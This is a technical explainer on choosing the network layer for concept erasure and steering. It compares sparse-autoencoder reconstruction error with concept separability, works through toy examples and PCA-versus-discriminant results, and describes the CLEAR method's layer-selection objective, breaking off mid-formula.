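# Reconstruction quality and concept separability as guides to where a concept lives in a neural network

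## What does it mean for a concept to live at a layer, and how is that measured?

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, which the next layer takes as input. A language model computes one activation per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), and each activation typically holds several hundred to several thousand numbers. Researchers can change what a network produces by changing these numbers while it runs. In *steering*, they add a vector to the activations to push the output towards some concept. In *concept erasure*, they try to stop a model from producing a concept, such as nudity in generated videos, without changing anything else.

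Both jobs usually require *layer selection*, which means choosing the depth at which to act. One criterion is how accurately a tool can rebuild a layer's activations from a simpler description. Another is how clearly the layer separates the target concept from everything else. These criteria can favour different layers, and a precise definition of what it means for a concept to be "at" a layer helps explain why.

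### Layers add to a running total

Most current language and video models are transformers. A transformer layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token on its own. Neither part overwrites the activation. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, each adds its output to what was already there. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the activation after layer $\ell$ is

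$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the total after the attention step. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The activation at layer 20 is therefore the original encoding of the token plus everything that 20 layers have added to it. Whatever layer 5 contributed is still in the sum at layer 15, unless something in between cancelled it.

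A concept therefore has no single location in the network. We can only ask at which layer it is easiest to find, is least mixed with other things, or affects the output most.

In a text-to-video model, one network (the text encoder) turns the prompt into activations, which guide a second network as it generates the video. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) introduces CLEAR, a method that erases concepts from such models by changing activations in the text encoder. In that paper, "layer" means a depth in the text encoder.

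### Specifying the concept by examples

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. This definition can't be computed directly, so in practice researchers specify a concept by examples. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats a concept as just a set of examples, because people use examples to interpret a network's internal units.

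The examples form a *positive set*, which contains the target concept, and a *negative set* without it. The negative set serves as a sample of the non-target concepts, meaning everything else that the activations carry. For CLEAR, Xie and colleagues had a language model write matched pairs of prompts. In one pair, both prompts describe a stunt performer over a desert landscape, backlit and with motion blur, but only the positive prompt includes a parachute.

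Because the desert, the light and the performer are the same in both prompts, any difference between the two sets of activations should come from the parachute. If the negative prompt had described a kitchen, the difference would also have reflected deserts, daylight and the outdoors. The choice of negative set also determines how hard the test is. Parachutes are presumably easier to tell from kitchens than from kites and hang-gliders, so a result against one negative set may not hold against another.

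### Detected, isolated, or causally effective

With the examples in hand, "the concept lives at this layer" can mean at least three things.

Saying that a concept lives at a layer can mean that the concept can be detected there. The usual test is a linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on the layer's activations to tell positive examples of the concept from negative ones. If the probe is accurate on examples that were not used in training, the activations contain information about the concept that a weighted sum can extract.

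Saying that a concept lives at a layer can mean that it is *isolated* there, so that whatever carries the parachute carries little else. A probe can be accurate even when the concept is not isolated, because it might rely on a direction in activation space (a particular pattern of change across the layer's activation values) that encodes parachutes and falling together. Deleting that direction would remove both. Zhang and colleagues draw a related distinction for the internal units of the tool described below. A unit detects a concept if it is active on every example of it, even if it is also active on other things. It separates the concept if it is active on every example and inactive on everything else. A unit that is active on all tigers and all cars detects tigers but does not separate them from cars. The target concept is *entangled* with other concepts when they share directions or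 units, so that changing one changes the others.

Or it can mean that *changing* the concept at that layer changes the output. In a common test called activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy part of the activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and check whether the second run's output shifts toward the first's.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares detection with causal effect in a vision transformer trained to count objects in simple images. In the middle layers, probes on the image patches containing objects recovered the total count poorly, yet copying one of these patches from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes on the same kind of patch were more than 90 per cent accurate, but copying the patch had no effect. Probes could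 also find the count in the summary token, which the network uses to make its prediction, from the middle layers on, although copying that token affected the answer only in the last layers. Detection therefore failed as a guide to causal effect in both directions, though this was one small network on an artificial task.

The gap also appears in large language models. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that detects true statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Only about 12 per cent of the internal units the probe relied on overlapped with those that drove the model's answers. Removing units from the overlap flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs, while removing an equal number that only the probe used flipped 6 per cent. The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. In three models that handle several kinds of input,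 *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found the best probing layer anywhere from 29 to 100 per cent of the way through the network, while the best steering layer was always between 48 and 74 per cent.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a partial explanation from two Gemma-2 models. Units in the first half of the network mostly respond to patterns in the input and have almost no direct effect on which words come out, while units in the last third show the reverse pattern. For example, when they strongly amplified a unit at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary", the model repeated "school" and produced little else, as though it were continuing from "primary". Amplifying a unit linked to hair at layer 22, at a suitable strength, produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

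Causal tests of where a concept lives can disagree with one another too. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. They corrupted the subject of a prompt with noise, restored the activations around one layer, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this recovered. Then they edited the facts at various layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result raised that to only 94.8 per cent. A successful edit is also weak evidence of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that well-optimised edits at random places in a model could be as effective as retraining the whole model.

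Much of the dispute about where concepts live comes from treating detection, isolation and causal effect as one property. For example, someone might find that probe accuracy peaks at layer 12, conclude that the concept is "in" layer 12, and edit there. The evidence above gives little reason to expect that edit to work. To erase a concept at a layer, the concept must have a causal effect there, or it will remain in the output after the edit. It must also be isolated from other concepts, or the edit will remove some of them too.

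### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

Most of this work breaks activations into parts using a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained separately on the activations of a larger one. The SAE represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These features are the "units" of the previous paragraphs. Each feature has a direction in activation space and, for any given input, an activation strength.

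An SAE of the standard kind, which CLEAR also uses, works like this:

1. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes one score per feature. It sets negative scores to zero: $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$.
2. The result $f$ is the sparse code, a long list of activation strengths in which nearly every entry is zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results: $\hat h = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the directions.
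4. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1 .$$

The first term of the loss is the *reconstruction error*, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the activation strengths, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild every activation by using thousands of features at once, which would explain nothing. Penalising the number of active features directly would give gradient-based training almost no signal, as Barez and colleagues explain, because that number stays flat under small changes to the weights and then jumps. They also point out that the SAE could lower the penalty without making the code any sparser, by shrinking all its strengths and lengthening its directions to compensate. Designers usually prevent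 this by fixing every direction at length one. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest scores.

Ideally, the activation for the parachute prompt would break down into a parachute feature, a desert feature, a backlighting feature and a few others, but the loss doesn't require this. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that each feature of a standard SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so the design assumes that such a boundary can separate a concept from the others. When no flat boundary can do so, standard SAEs tend to miss the concept.

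### Comparing reconstruction across layers

Raw reconstruction error is a poor way to compare layers, because activations differ in scale from one layer to the next. An error of 5 is large where the activations vary by 10 in total and trivial where they vary by 1,000. The usual remedy is to divide by the total variance. This gives the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

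where $\bar h$ is the average activation and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many inputs. An FVU of 0 is perfect reconstruction, and an SAE that always returned the average would score 1. In the example, the two layers have FVUs of 0.5 and 0.005. *FineScope* (2025) uses an objective of this form for the same reason, to make errors comparable when training SAEs at several layers.

FVU corrects for differences in scale between layers but not within a layer. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large values put most of the variance into a single direction. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

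"Reconstruction" can also mean recovering the network's original *input* from the activations at some layer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely produce different activations in standard decoder-only language models, which generate text one token at a time. Their algorithm reconstructs the prompt token by token, trying candidates until one produces the observed activation. Given the activations at one layer of GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

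In that sense every layer of such a model preserves the whole prompt, so input recovery cannot rank the layers. The proof does not cover text encoders like the one CLEAR modifies. For nine image networks, by contrast, *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how much of each layer's own input can be recovered from its output. In seven of them, the share fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10 and 40 per cent in the last. The paper's score is one minus a ratio of error to variance, so it looks like an FVU result, but it measures how well a layer's input is rebuilt. From here on, reconstruction means rebuilding a layer's activations from an SAE's sparse code.

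### What depends on the choice of layer

The rival criterion is *separability*, which informally means how well one can tell target from non-target examples by their activations at a given layer. There are several ways to measure it, all of which need the positive and negative sets, which reconstruction error does not use.

The choice of layer can determine whether an intervention works. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, steered two small language models towards particular entities. Steering changed the models' completions at the layer selected using a per-layer diagnostic, but had no effect at the middle layer, the usual default.

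Erasing a concept at the wrong layer can also damage the output. Xie and colleagues removed nudity from the video model Wan2.2-5B at eleven different depths and measured the *generative rate*, the percentage of frames in which a detector still finds the concept. The rate was 67.3 per cent without erasure, and with erasure it ranged from 1.5 per cent at layer 14 to 32.9 per cent at layer 18. The score for how well the videos matched their prompts fell from 23.1 without erasure to 19.3 at layer 18 and 7.4 at layer 14. Some decline is unavoidable because the prompts described nudity. But at all eight layers where erasure brought the rate below 12 per cent, the score fell by more than half, which suggests that erasure also removed much of the other content in the videos.

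Testing every layer this way is slow, so a criterion computed from the activations alone is appealing. Xie and colleagues argue against using reconstruction quality, the natural candidate because SAE training already measures it. They claim that a layer can preserve general information well, and an SAE can reconstruct it well, while target and non-target concepts remain mixed in that layer. For example, an SAE scores as well for accurately reconstructing a blend of parachute and desert as for accurately reconstructing a parachute alone.

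## Why can a layer be reconstructed well and still mix the target with other concepts?

A low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a layer separates the target from other concepts, because the error is calculated the same way whatever the target is and depends mainly on what varies most in the activations.

### The error is the same for every concept

Reconstruction error doesn't depend on concept labels, so it ranks the layers the same way for every concept. Suppose an engineer trains SAEs on one collection of activations at 24 layers and finds the lowest FVU at layer 13. An engineer who chooses by FVU would then use layer 13 for parachutes, nudity and Van Gogh's style. If these concepts are easiest to isolate at different depths, as Xie and colleagues argue, layer 13 must be the wrong choice for at least some of them.

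This holds only for a fixed collection of activations. If some SAEs are trained on parachute prompts and others on nudity prompts, their errors can be lowest at different layers. Xie and colleagues wrote separate prompts for each concept, but a version of CLEAR guided by reconstruction alone still chose layers 13 to 15 for all three concepts they compared. Even with separate prompts, a low error on parachute prompts means only that the SAE reconstructs the activations from those prompts well, including the parts that represent deserts and backlighting.

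### Large components dominate the error

Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, explain with a short derivation why some concepts count for much more than others in the error. Their aim was to make language models forget facts about certain fictitious authors while remembering others. They suppose that an activation is a sum of components, one per concept:

$$h = \sum_j m_j .$$

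For the parachute prompt, one component would represent the parachute and another the desert. The *energy* of concept $j$ is the average squared length of its component, $E_j = \mathbb{E}\lVert m_j\rVert^2$. If the component averages to zero, its energy is also its variance. Energy depends on how often a concept appears and how strongly. A component with a squared length of 100 on one input in a thousand has an energy of about 0.1, the same as one with a squared length of 0.1 on every input.

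Now split the rebuilt activation in the same way, $\hat h = \sum_j \hat m_j$, and let $C_j$ be the share of concept $j$'s energy that the SAE captures:

$$C_j = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert m_j - \hat m_j\rVert^2}{E_j}.$$

This share is 1 if the SAE rebuilds the component perfectly and 0 if it does no better than leaving the component out. Expanding the reconstruction error gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\Big\lVert \sum_j (m_j-\hat m_j)\Big\rVert^2 = \sum_j \mathbb{E}\lVert m_j-\hat m_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq k}\mathbb{E}\langle m_j-\hat m_j,\; m_k-\hat m_k\rangle .$$

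If the errors for different concepts are uncorrelated, the last sum is zero. By the definition of $C_j$, what remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j).$$

Capturing a little more of concept $j$ therefore lowers the loss by $E_j$ times the improvement. When an SAE has limited capacity, training lowers the loss most by using that capacity for high-energy concepts.

The formula also limits what a good FVU can guarantee. No term can exceed the sum, so a concept's lost energy is at most the total error. If the components are also uncorrelated, their energies add up to the total variance. An SAE with an FVU of 1 per cent may then have lost all of a concept that accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance, but it can have lost at most half of one that accounts for 2 per cent.

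The derivation needs strong assumptions. The components must average to zero and be uncorrelated with one another, although concepts such as parachutes and skies tend to appear together. The reconstructed activation must also split into one part per concept, with uncorrelated errors, but a trained SAE provides no unique way to make that split. Zehavi and colleagues present the result as an account of the incentives the loss creates, not as a theorem about trained SAEs. They add that a low-energy concept can still be important to the model.

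They then estimated the size of the gap in real activations, four layers from the end of a small Qwen model. The background was text about the authors the model should remember, together with Wikipedia text. They found the three directions in which the background activations varied most and removed those directions from the activations for the authors to be forgotten. They then measured the variance along the three strongest directions in what was left. The total was 3,787,695 for the background and 11,517 for the remainder, about 329 times smaller. If these were the energies of two concepts, capturing another 0.3% of the background's energy would lower the loss as much as capturing all of the target's.

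The remainder can contain things other than the target authors, and the removed directions can contain part of the target, so Zehavi and colleagues do not claim that the target as a whole has 329 times less energy. They do report a far larger gap than they got by splitting the same data at random. Some of the background energy may also have little to do with other authors. In the larger Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan identified held 99.9 per cent of the variance at the middle layer.

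The gap in variance was probably also smaller for the SAEs that Zehavi and colleagues trained, because they first standardised the activations, rescaling each number to have a variance of 1. The total variance then equals the count of numbers, which is a few thousand at most, so the variance of 3.8 million must have been measured before rescaling. Standardising still leaves some imbalance, because a pattern shared by many numbers has far more variance than one shared by only a few.

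### A worked example with two layers

A toy case shows how far reconstruction quality and concept separability can diverge. Each layer below has only two directions, $x$ and $y$, and the target concept is present in half of the inputs. An autoencoder can keep only one direction, and it minimises its error by keeping the one with more variance.

The ratio $d'$ measures separability. It is the difference between the average target and the average non-target example, divided by the standard deviation within each group. A related measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen target example scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target example, so 0.5 is chance. The AUC figures here assume bell-shaped distributions.

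In layer A, the mean of $x$ is $+1$ when the target is present and $-1$ when it is absent, and unrelated background adds a variance of 99 to $x$. The other direction, $y$, is noise with a variance of 1. The autoencoder keeps $x$, which has a total variance of 100, and loses $y$, so its FVU is $1/101$, or about 1 per cent. But $d'$ is only $2/\sqrt{99}$, about 0.2, and the AUC is about 0.56, barely better than guessing.

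In layer B, $x$ carries only background, with a variance of 9. The variance of $y$ is 10, of which 9 comes from the target shifting it to $+3$ or $-3$ and 1 comes from noise. The autoencoder keeps $y$ and loses $x$, so its FVU is $9/19$, about 47 per cent, but $d'$ is 6 and the AUC is above 0.999. An engineer would choose layer B based on separability, but reconstruction would favour layer A, where the target is barely detectable.

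The criteria can also agree. If the background variance in layer B is only 0.05, the FVU falls to about 0.5 per cent and $d'$ stays at 6, so layer B beats layer A on both criteria. If the background variance instead rises from 9 to 11, the autoencoder switches to $x$ and loses the target entirely, although the FVU hardly changes, from 47.4 to 47.6 per cent.

| | Layer A | Layer B | B with background 0.05 | B with background 11 |
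|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along $x$ | 100 | 9 | 0.05 | 11 |
| Variance along $y$ | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Direction kept | $x$ | $y$ | $y$ | $x$ |
| FVU | 1% | 47% | 0.5% | 48% |
| $d'$ in the layer | 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $d'$ after reconstruction | 0.2 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The energy formula can explain why an SAE drops a concept, but layer A also shows that a concept can be fully captured and still be entangled. The autoencoder keeps all of $x$, so it captures 100 per cent of the target's energy, and the target is perfectly rebuilt according to the formula. The target is still useless for an intervention because it is added to a much larger background along the same direction.

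### Principal components and discriminants

Statisticians have known a version of this problem for decades. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the best linear method for reconstructing data from a fixed number of directions. It finds the direction $w$ along which the data vary most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. The first component maximises $w^\top \Sigma w$ over directions of length one, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the data. The autoencoder in the example does the same.

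Fisher's linear discriminant uses labels and maximises a different quantity:

$$\frac{\big(w^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)\big)^2}{w^\top \Sigma_w w},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the averages of the two groups and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance within the groups. The ratio is the square of $d'$ along $w$. Variance that has nothing to do with the groups makes a direction more attractive to someone using PCA and less attractive to someone using Fisher's method.

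In the early 1980s, researchers commonly kept the components with the most variance before looking for clusters. Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved for a mixture of two normal distributions that this practice has no general justification. How well component $k$ separates the groups depends on

$$\theta_k = \frac{\big(a_k^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)\big)^2}{\lambda_k},$$

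where $a_k$ is the component's direction and $\lambda_k$ its variance. A large variance does nothing by itself to raise $\theta_k$, since it appears in the denominator. In layer B with a background of 11, the leading component has $\theta = 0$ and the second has $\theta = 36/10 = 3.6$.

Chang also constructed data in which the components with the largest and smallest variances held the information about the groups. Scrucca (2015), in *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering*, recreated that example with 300 points and 15 variables. Plots of the first two components showed no clusters, which appeared only when the first component was plotted against the fifteenth. Scrucca's method, which chooses directions that bring out clusters, found a single direction that separated them clearly.

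The same thing happens with images. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, trained a classifier on images reduced to their leading components, which held 90 per cent of the pixel variation. It reached 45 per cent accuracy. A classifier trained on the trailing components, which held only 20 per cent of the variation, reached 55 per cent. Among autoencoders with equal reconstruction error, accuracy on a ten-class task ranged from 50 to almost 90 per cent. For images without backgrounds, however, the directions that were good for reconstruction were also good for classification, much as in layer B when its background is nearly silent.

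Whether a well-reconstructed layer also separates the target from other concepts seems to depend on the amount of irrelevant variation. In *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, a 2026 study of noisy observations, the first four principal components were the most useful for recovering a system's hidden state when noise was low. As the noise grew, the useful information moved to the next four. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for linear models in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*. Reconstruction is the better training method when irrelevant features are small, but when they are large, it is better to train a model to give similar representations to altered copies of the same input.

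These results apply only partly to SAEs. PCA uses the same few directions for every input, while an SAE can use a different handful of features each time from a dictionary of thousands. A rare concept with a strong effect on the activation could therefore get its own feature even though it adds little to the overall variance. SAEs still favour high-energy concepts, but less strongly than PCA, which Zehavi and colleagues describe as the extreme case.

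### How activation size distorts comparisons between layers

Raw reconstruction error, unlike FVU, also depends on the scale of a layer's activations. This matters for CLEAR, which trains a single SAE shared by all the layers and uses raw squared error in its training loss.

Activations do tend to grow with depth. Each layer adds an update $f$ to the running total $r$, and the new squared length is

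$$\lVert r+f\rVert^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2 + 2\langle r,f\rangle + \lVert f\rVert^2 .$$

The last term is never negative, so the total gets longer unless the update points far enough in the opposite direction. If the updates all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, the total's length grows with the square root of the number of updates. If each update's length is instead proportional to the current total's length, and its angle to the total stays the same, the total grows exponentially. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports exponential growth in several language models, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) attributes the same observation to Heimersheim and Turner (2023).

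If activation vectors grew by 10 per cent per layer, they would be about ten times longer after 24 layers. Since the error is squared, an SAE with the same FVU at both ends would have a raw error almost a hundred times larger at the last layer. Choosing a layer by raw error would then favour early layers for a reason unrelated to any concept.

How much activations grow depends on the architecture, so anyone comparing layers should measure it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rescales the running total at each step to keep its size roughly constant. In the experiments of *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), activations in standard models were up to 120 times as long as those in a design that controls for this growth. The growth may also carry information. *LayerRoPE* (2026) interprets it as a code for depth that the network learns.

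FVU corrects for overall size, but layers also differ in how many directions share the variance, sometimes called their effective dimension. Layer A is close to one-dimensional, with 99 per cent of its variance along $x$, so an autoencoder that keeps one direction can reconstruct it very well. Layer B has almost equal variance in both directions. A fixed number of features will generally leave less variance unexplained in a layer like A, whatever the concepts are.

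In real models this difference can be large. Delisle and Tan found that one direction accounted for 93 to 94 per cent of the variance at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B but only 11 per cent at the final layer. Suppose an SAE reconstructed that direction perfectly at both layer 12 and the final layer, and left 20 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained. Its FVU would be about 1.3 per cent at layer 12 and about 18 per cent at the final layer, even though it reconstructed everything outside that direction equally well at both.

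Normalising each activation before training helps, at least in some models. For published GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the overall FVU on the original activations, but only 1.03 times on normalised ones. However, the choice of normalisation can change which SAE looks better. When they rescaled Qwen-2.5-7B's activations to even out the variance across directions, the resulting SAE had 39.4 per cent less error outside the dominant direction, but its total error was 2.4 times the standard value.

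### An entangled layer or an entangled reconstruction

A layer can have a good reconstruction score despite either of two failures, which need different remedies. In the first, the layer itself may be entangled, as layer A is. A better SAE cannot help in that case, because the target and the background already overlap in the activations it has to reconstruct, so the engineer needs another layer.

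The target may also be separable in the layer's activations, but the SAE discards it or blends it with other concepts. In layer B with a background of 11, for example, the target is easy to find in the activations, but the SAE leaves it out of the reconstruction. The engineer could then keep the layer and change the SAE, for instance by allowing it more features.

Blending can happen even when reconstruction is perfect. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows this for a linear autoencoder whose feature directions, the columns of a matrix $W$, have length one and are at right angles. Rotating the features among themselves by any matrix $Q$ gives $W' = WQ$, and

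$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top ,$$

so the reconstruction of every input is unchanged. In layer B, take an autoencoder that keeps both directions, with one feature for the background and one for the target. The FVU is zero and the target feature has a $d'$ of 6. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees and the FVU is still zero, but each feature now mixes target and background, and its $d'$ is only about 1.9. A probe that reads both features together loses nothing. Someone who deletes one of them removes half of the target's energy and half of the background's.

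The sparsity requirement in an SAE is meant to prevent such mixtures, since an SAE can usually describe each input with fewer active units when each unit represents a separate feature. How well this works varies. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data built from known features, some far more common than others. All four explained 71 per cent of the variance, but the best design recovered 43 per cent of the true features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, mostly the common ones.

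Delisle and Tan found something similar in GPT-2 when they trained TopK SAEs with an added penalty on how strongly the features activate. The FVU outside the dominant direction barely changed, from 0.1394 to 0.1387, but the share of the 50 most important features that reappeared in SAEs trained from a different random start rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. Evidently, SAEs can reconstruct activations almost equally well with quite different features. CLEAR's SAE already includes a similar penalty, so it should be less prone to this instability.

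A model trained on neutrino detector data provides an example outside language. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on the full activations predicted errors in the estimated direction of a neutrino with an AUC of 0.925. No single SAE feature passed the paper's validation tests for the same property. A weighted sum of the layer's activations could extract the information, but the SAE had not isolated it in one feature.

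Researchers can tell these failures apart by measuring separability on the original activations, the reconstructed activations, and individual features, using the same positive and negative examples each time. Poor separability in the original activations suggests the problem is in the layer. If separability is good there but poor after reconstruction, the SAE has discarded the concept. If it is still good after reconstruction but poor for every individual feature, the SAE has spread the concept over several features or blended it with other concepts. Even when separability is good in the original activations, the layer may still mix the target with something else, because a probe can be accurate while using a direction that the two share.

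Xie and colleagues focus mainly on entangled layers, while Zehavi and colleagues focus on the SAE. Zehavi's team kept the layer fixed, without claiming that it was the best one, and added a contrastive loss to the SAE's training. In their data, activations for authors to be forgotten overlapped heavily with those for authors to be remembered, so their layer may have been entangled as well. CLEAR also does not fully separate the two problems, because it computes its separability score from SAE features. A poor score could mean that the target is entangled at that layer or that the shared SAE represents the layer badly.

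## How does a separability objective choose a layer?

CLEAR learns a preference for each candidate layer. During training, it scores how well an SAE's features separate the target concept from everything else, and raises the preferences of layers that score well. After training, it removes the concept at the layer with the highest preference.

The candidates are the 24 layers of a text encoder based on T5, a language model from Google. Xie and colleagues don't change the video generator, which receives the altered text activations. CLEAR therefore can't remove something that the generator tends to add but the prompt's activations don't represent, because the encoder contains nothing to subtract.

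### A preference for every layer

A layer's position is a whole number, so gradient descent cannot adjust it in small steps. CLEAR instead learns one positive number per layer, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_L$, which all start out equal. At each training step it turns these preferences into weights that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\big((\log \alpha_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}\exp\big((\log \alpha_j + g_j)/\tau\big)} .$$

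Here $g_k$ is random noise and $\tau$ is the temperature. The formula is the Gumbel-Softmax, from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016). It adapts an older method for making a random choice with given probabilities. The older method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each layer, computes $g_k = -\log(-\log u)$, adds it to $\log \alpha_k$, and picks the layer with the largest total. If the preferences $\alpha_k$ sum to one, it picks layer $k$ with probability $\alpha_k$. Gradient descent can't learn through that last step, so the Gumbel-Softmax replaces it with a smooth weighting. The noise ensures that training also tries layers other than the one with the highest current preference.

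The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to a single choice. Jang and colleagues explain that lowering it makes the choice more nearly discrete but the gradients more erratic, so they start with a high temperature and gradually reduce it. Xie and colleagues lower $\tau$ linearly from 1.0 to 0.1.

Suppose three layers have preferences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and ignore the noise. At $\tau = 1$ the weights equal the preferences. At $\tau = 0.1$ the formula raises each preference to the tenth power and rescales the results to sum to one, so the weights become 99.4, 0.6 and 0.01 per cent.

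Concentrated weights at the end of training are therefore weak evidence that one layer is much better than the rest. Xie and colleagues report that the highest-weighted layer ends with more than 90 per cent of the weight and the next with less than 5 per cent, and they cite this in support of acting at a single layer. The falling temperature alone would produce much of this concentration. Even with equal preferences for all 24 layers, about four in five draws at $\tau = 0.1$ would put over 90 per cent of the weight on one layer, although the layer would change from draw to draw.

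### How CLEAR scores a layer

All the layers share one SAE with 131,072 features. This is possible because each encoder block produces activations of the same length. Xie and colleagues train a new SAE for each target concept.

Let $f_{neg}^{(i)}$ be the activation of feature $i$ on the negative prompts, which lack the target. CLEAR computes two numbers between 0 and 1 for each feature, a *shared mask* and a *specificity mask*:

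$$m_{shared}^{(i)} = \frac{f_{neg}^{(i)}}{\max_k f_{neg}^{(k)} + \epsilon}, \qquad m_{spec}^{(i)} = 1 - m_{shared}^{(i)} .$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The feature most active on the negative prompts gets a shared mask of 1, and a feature that is silent on them gets 0. CLEAR then multiplies each feature's activation by each mask and adds up the results. This gives $S_{uni}$, the activation that the target has in common with other concepts, and $S_{spe}$, the activation specific to the target. The contrastive loss compares the two:

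$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = \log\left(1 + \frac{S_{uni}}{S_{spe} + \epsilon}\right).$$

The paper does not specify which prompts the sums cover, but the natural reading is that they cover positive prompts. The example below has three features and two layers, C and D. In practice each layer would have its own masks, but here both layers use the same ones for simplicity.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | $S_{uni}$ | $S_{spe}$ | $\mathcal{L}_{con}$ |
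|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompts | 4 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| Shared mask | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | | | |
| Specificity mask | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | | | |
| Positive prompts, layer C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 1.23 |
| Positive prompts, layer D | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Layer D has the lower loss, so CLEAR would shift its preferences towards D. At layer C, the parachute prompts mostly activate the same feature as prompts without a parachute, while at layer D they mostly activate a feature that the other prompts don't activate.

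The loss has a simpler form. Each feature's two masks add up to 1, so $S_{uni} + S_{spe}$ is just the total activation, and leaving out $\epsilon$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{con} = -\log\frac{S_{spe}}{S_{uni}+S_{spe}} .$$

Minimising the loss therefore maximises the share of activation that counts as specific, which is 29 per cent at C and 79 per cent at D. Doubling every activation at a layer would quadruple the raw reconstruction error but leave this share unchanged, so $\mathcal{L}_{con}$ avoids raw error's bias towards layers with small activations.

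### Training the SAE and the preferences in turn

A layer's score depends on how well the SAE represents that layer, while the SAE should spend its capacity on layers that still have a chance of winning. Xie and colleagues therefore alternate between two updates:

1. They hold the layer weights fixed and train the SAE to rebuild the activations, with more emphasis on layers that currently have more weight.
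2. They hold the SAE fixed and adjust the preferences to lower $\mathcal{L}_{CLEAR} = \mathcal{L}_{con} + \mathcal{L}_{SAE}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{SAE}$ is the reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty.

They repeat this 2,500 times for most concepts and 3,750 times for nudity, which takes about two hours on one H100 GPU.

The contrastive loss is used only in the preference update, while the SAE is held fixed. It therefore affects the features only by changing which layers the SAE trains on.

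After training, CLEAR keeps the layer with the largest $\alpha$ and attaches the SAE there. For each new prompt, it computes the sparse code $f$, keeps the part that the specificity mask marks as target, and subtracts this from the activation $h$:

$$v_{tar} = W_{dec}(f \odot m_{spec}), \qquad h' = h - \gamma\, v_{tar},$$

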